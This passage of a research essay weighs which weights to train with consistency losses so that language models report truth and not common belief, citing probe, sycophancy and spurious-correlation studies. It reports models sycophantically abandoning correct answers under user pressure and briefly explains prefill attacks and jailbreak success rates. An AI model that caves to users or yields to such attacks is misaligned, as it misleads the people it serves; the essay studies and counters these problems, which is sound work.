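| False but popular | −1 | +1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| False and unpopular | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The original model gets both middle rows wrong, and new final weights correct them without changing the features. If the last activations don't contain t, no final weights can distinguish a true unpopular claim from a false one, because both produce the same activations.

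Training on a negation-consistency loss can't find the better weights, even when t is present. Negating a claim reverses both t and c, since people who accept a claim reject its negation. If the final weights are a and b, a claim's score is at + bc and its negation's score is −(at + bc). The two probabilities add up to 1 whatever a and b are, so the consistency term is always 0 and doesn't change the weights.

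Adding the confidence term from CCS makes this worse because it rewards scores further from 0. The true but unpopular claim starts at −0.8, so training pushes its score further down by raising the weight on c and lowering the weight on t. Training on the false but popular claim changes the weights in the same way. Claims on which truth and belief agree raise both weights equally, so they don't reduce the difference between them.

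A different loss, built from implications, might favour t over c. If most people accept a premise but reject something that follows from it, c violates the implication and t satisfies it. The loss would not rule out a popular account of the world that had no such contradictions.

### What training all the weights adds

Training the whole model can supply a missing feature. If an earlier layer computes t and a later one drops it, training can preserve t through to the end. If no layer computes t, training may be able to build it from other features the model represents. Finetuning whole models in the weak-to-strong experiments evidently did something similar.

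But training can also reshape the features until the loss is low. For example, it could create a feature n that is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one containing "not". A score of 10n then gives a plain statement a probability of nearly 1 and its negation a probability of nearly 0. The CCS loss is almost 0, even though the score contains no information about truth.

Freezing the earlier weights prevents this only if the last activations don't encode n, and they probably do encode the word "not". The final layer can also learn to answer "yes" to everything if some activation is nearly constant across prompts. So a developer who trains only the final layer would still need the main loss, or something like the normalisation in CCS, to rule out the simplest degenerate solutions.

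The final layer also affects how well the rest of the network can learn. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that, in ordinary pretraining, this layer suppresses 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm before the gradient reaches the earlier weights. A consistency loss placed directly on the activations would avoid this bottleneck.

### Whether truth reaches the last activations

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, measured what a new output on frozen weights can gain when it has labels. They trained linear probes on the last activations of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that are now old, and compared them with the models' own answers on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK):

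| Dataset | GPT2-XL's answers | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J's answers | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe was always more accurate than the model's own answers. Usually at least one of the two was unsure, so Liu and colleagues argue that the gap mostly doesn't come from a model "knowing" one thing and stating another. The probe was much better calibrated, and some of its advantage came from handling uncertain answers better. CREAK was the only dataset where the probe was often confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, and the probe made many errors there too. The probe had also trained on many labelled examples, whereas the model answered without any.

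Finetuning GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. With labels, changing earlier weights therefore helped on two of the three datasets. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the original model's also beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the linear probe on the last activations had missed some of what the model could use.

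The tests of VINC-S used 96 Quirky Models, which Mallen and colleagues created from eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models make systematic errors in Bob's contexts, but a probe trained with correct labels on their last activations had an AUROC of 0.862 there, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's contexts. In the toy example's terms, t was present in the activations, but the model gave it too little weight.

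Finding t without labels from Bob's contexts was harder. In Alice's contexts the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe trained there could learn either. When tested on Bob's contexts, probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions after being trained on Alice's easy ones. That recovers 75% of the gap between a probe that copies Bob's errors and one trained on the truth.

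CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when it also trained on the remaining unlabelled questions, including Bob's.

A developer who wants a separate truth output might therefore do better to attach it to a middle layer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also takes its truth directions from middle layers, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of Mistral-7B. The token-scoring weights cannot be attached there because they take only the last activations as input.

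### Reweighting features with labels

The toy example closely resembles an older problem in image recognition. A classifier learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and then relies heavily on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept such a classifier's features and trained a new last layer on a small set in which the background did not predict the bird. They measured accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. Two of their four tasks used text and the language model BERT:

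| Task | Misleading feature | Original classifier | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradiction between sentences (MultiNLI) | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and it needs group labels for all the training data. The new last layer did about as well overall, but it lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on the birds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on the comments.

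Retraining only the last layer has limits that matter for truthfulness. When a simple feature matched the label in every training image and the intended feature was complex, retraining the last layer could not recover the intended feature. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet classifier to judge objects by shape instead of texture raised its reliance on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found it still susceptible to misleading features.

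Updating only the final layer also requires labelled examples where the two features disagree. For truthfulness, that would mean a trusted set of popular falsehoods and unpopular truths. Reweighting works when the training data favour the right feature, but a negation-consistency loss does not favour it over the other.

### How well a frozen network generalises

Freezing the earlier weights may help on questions unlike the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two kinds of training on image tasks, always with labels. For instance, a classifier that had trained on sketches had to recognise photographs of the same objects. The average accuracies were:

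| Training | Images like the training set | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New last layer first, then all the weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Their explanation is that full training changes features only in directions that the training data cover. Suppose the network's feature is x + y, the right answer is 2x + 2y, and y is 0 in every training example. Training only the last weight sets it to 2, which gives the right answer for every y. Training everything, with the last weight starting at 0, ends near a feature of 1.6x + y and a last weight of 1.25. The output is then 2x + 1.25y, which fits all the training examples but is wrong whenever y isn't 0. Fitting the last layer before training everything leaves less error to correct, so the features move less. On one dataset they moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary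 full training.

The advantage disappears when the original features are poor. With a weaker pretrained network, full training reached 71% on different images, while training only the last layer reached 66%. Full training also scored nearly 10 points higher when the new images closely resembled the old ones.

The result is encouraging for using a consistency loss on checkable questions to improve answers to uncheckable ones. But these experiments had correct labels and a good target. If the consistency loss favours common belief over truth, a frozen network will generalise common belief just as reliably.

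### Editing the final layer of a language model

Recent language-model research comes closest to final-layer training with a method that leaves the stored weights alone. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, start from pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompt, for example one that keeps a correct answer when the user objects and one that gives in. They record the last activations for each reply and find the few directions along which the differences vary most. When the model answers a new prompt, the method rescales the activations along those directions:

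h′ = h − αVVᵀh

where V contains the directions and α sets the strength. The effect on the scores is the same as replacing the output weights, W, with W(I − αVVᵀ) at selected tokens. If V in the toy example picks out common belief and α is 0.9, the score becomes 0.2t + 0.1c, and the true but unpopular claim goes from −0.8 to +0.1.

He and colleagues tested whether three models kept a correct answer after a false hint or an unfounded objection. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same pairs with DPO:

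| Model | Original accuracy | Final-layer edit | LoRA training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 47.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7% | 49.4% | 61.0% | 58.5% |

The edit helped every model, so part of the sycophancy came from how the final layer used its input. Training earlier weights helped more in every model, though only slightly more in Gemma. The edit also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of maths problems by 5.2% and raised its accuracy on hard science questions by 3.8%.

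Probes could predict the model's behaviour from enough randomly chosen directions in its activations, but editing along those directions had almost no effect on the behaviour. Finding directions that could change it required the labelled pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether a consistency loss could find them instead.

Other evidence suggests that full finetuning stores little of what it teaches in the output weights. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) examines where models keep facts learned in finetuning, and reports the same overall pattern of recall with the finetuned output weights as with the original ones. LoRA usually doesn't train those weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, found that LoRA left the output layer unchanged and produced a total weight change about one seventh as large as full finetuning did. So the LoRA experiments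 on consistency mostly test the opposite of a final-layer update, which is training the other layers and leaving the output layer fixed.

### Moving the loss through the network

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four places to apply a consistency loss. Two are familiar from the earlier experiments on sycophancy: the outputs (BCT) and the activations passed from layer to layer (ACT). The two new versions look inside each layer:

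- MLPCT compares activations inside the multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Its penalty is 1 minus the cosine between the two sets of activations, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 0.04.
- AttCT compares attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that always stays finite.

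The loss can apply at one point in the network and change weights elsewhere. In the main experiments, LoRA adapters changed the attention weights throughout the network, and the output weights stayed frozen even when the loss compared outputs.

The table shows the main results. The sycophancy columns give the share of the original bias that remained, averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The jailbreak column gives the success rate on one set of harmful requests. The prefill attack column gives the increase in compliance when the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. The last column gives the share of replies from Gemma-3-27B that a judge rated as highly distressed after a user had rejected 20 answers in a row.

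| Method | Sycophancy, held-out test | Sycophancy, MMLU | Jailbreaks | Prefill attacks | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 100% | 35% | 44% | 62% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | – | 65% | 90% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 37% | 0% (with BCT) | 89% |
| AttCT | 1.9% | 8.5% | 27% | 41% | 85% |

The table omits ACT's jailbreak result because the paper reports figures for it in one place but states in another that the test was not run.

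Losses on internal states nearly eliminated sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, while BCT barely reduced it. Irpan and colleagues had found BCT and ACT about equally effective, so the training settings may explain BCT's weak result here. On another benchmark, where the user describes their own views, the models still agreed with the user 78% to 84% of the time on average, down from 90%. A model that ignored the user's views would agree 50% of the time.

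A loss that compares activations over the prompt is useless against prefill attacks. These attacks add words after the prompt, and a language model's activations don't depend on later text, so the activations over the prompt are the same with and without the attack, and the loss is 0 before training begins. The distress test has a related problem, because the rejected answers and the user's complaints have no counterpart in the plain prompt. BCT avoids both problems by training directly on the desired reply.

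Training on one problem had mixed effects on others. BCT on jailbreak data also cut Gemma-3-27B's sycophancy to 42% of its original level, but MLPCT on sycophancy data made the model more easily distressed. The effect of distress training on jailbreaks is unclear, because the paper's main text reports a change from 0.49 to 0.87 as a rise in successful attacks, while an appendix reports it as a rise in refusals.

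Gautam and colleagues state that general ability stayed within 0.02% of the original, but their tables show larger changes. After training against prefill attacks, ACT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. Sycophancy training changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 1.6 points. The average score on maths, common sense and TruthfulQA changed by at most 1.3 points, so the models became better at resisting pressure without becoming noticeably more accurate overall.

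In Gemma-3-4B, applying the AttCT loss to only the last quarter of the layers removed nearly all the bias on MMLU, slightly more than applying it to every layer. The same restriction made MLPCT less effective. In both cases, adapters throughout the network could still change, so these results don't show that training only the late weights would be enough.

The researchers also copied activations from a model trained with ACT into the original model, on questions where only the trained model resisted the user's wrong suggestion. Copying one set of activations at layer 26 recovered 78% of the gain. The original output weights could already turn corrected activations into right answers, so training against sycophancy did not need to change them.

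### Training a few heads or layers

A developer can also train a small part of the network below the final layer. *REAL* (2025) selects attention heads and adjusts their outputs to make answers more truthful. In one version, preference training fits the adjustments for 32 heads. GPT-5-mini judged 75.2% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers truthful with this version, compared with 67.7% for what appears to be the same technique applied to heads chosen by an older method. The heads that matter may also stay much the same after further training. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores heads by how much they reveal about truthfulness, and finds that the scores in language models have correlations of about 0.77 to 0.98 with those in versions later finetuned to handle images and other media.

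Only one of these partial-training studies used a loss without labels, and it did not concern truth. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) trains a model to give similar numerical summaries to different excerpts from the same text. Training the last 2 of its 12 layers worked almost as well as training all of them. This result is better evidence for training late layers than for training only the final one, because two full layers can combine and move information in ways that a single set of output weights can't.

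### Choosing which weights to train

The table compares the options for a consistency loss. The entries for the token-scoring weights are mostly inferences, since the direct experiment is missing.

| | Separate truth output | Token-scoring weights only | LoRA or selected layers | All the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low; a program can save the activations once and reuse them | Low, but often hundreds of millions of weights | Moderate; gradients must pass through the network | Highest |
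| Reach | Reads features already present, at any layer | Reweights features in the last activations | Can move features and build some new ones | Can build and move features most freely |
| Side effects | None on the text | Possible in every prediction | Vary with the loss and task; sometimes large | Potentially the largest |
| Degenerate solutions | Any prominent feature that fits the loss | The same, plus giving one answer to everything | Can also reshape features to fit the loss | The same, with the fewest limits |
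| Generalisation | Good if the features are good and the loss picks the right one | Unknown for consistency losses | Mixed across behaviours | Can be worse on unfamiliar inputs, at least in image tasks |

A developer could first train the separate output on labels as a test, even if the final method will use none. The test needs claims on which truth and common belief disagree. If the supervised output can't separate the true claims from the false ones using the last activations, a consistency loss on the token-scoring weights probably won't either, and the developer would have to train earlier layers. If it can, the features are good enough, but the developer still needs a consistency rule that truth satisfies and common belief does not.
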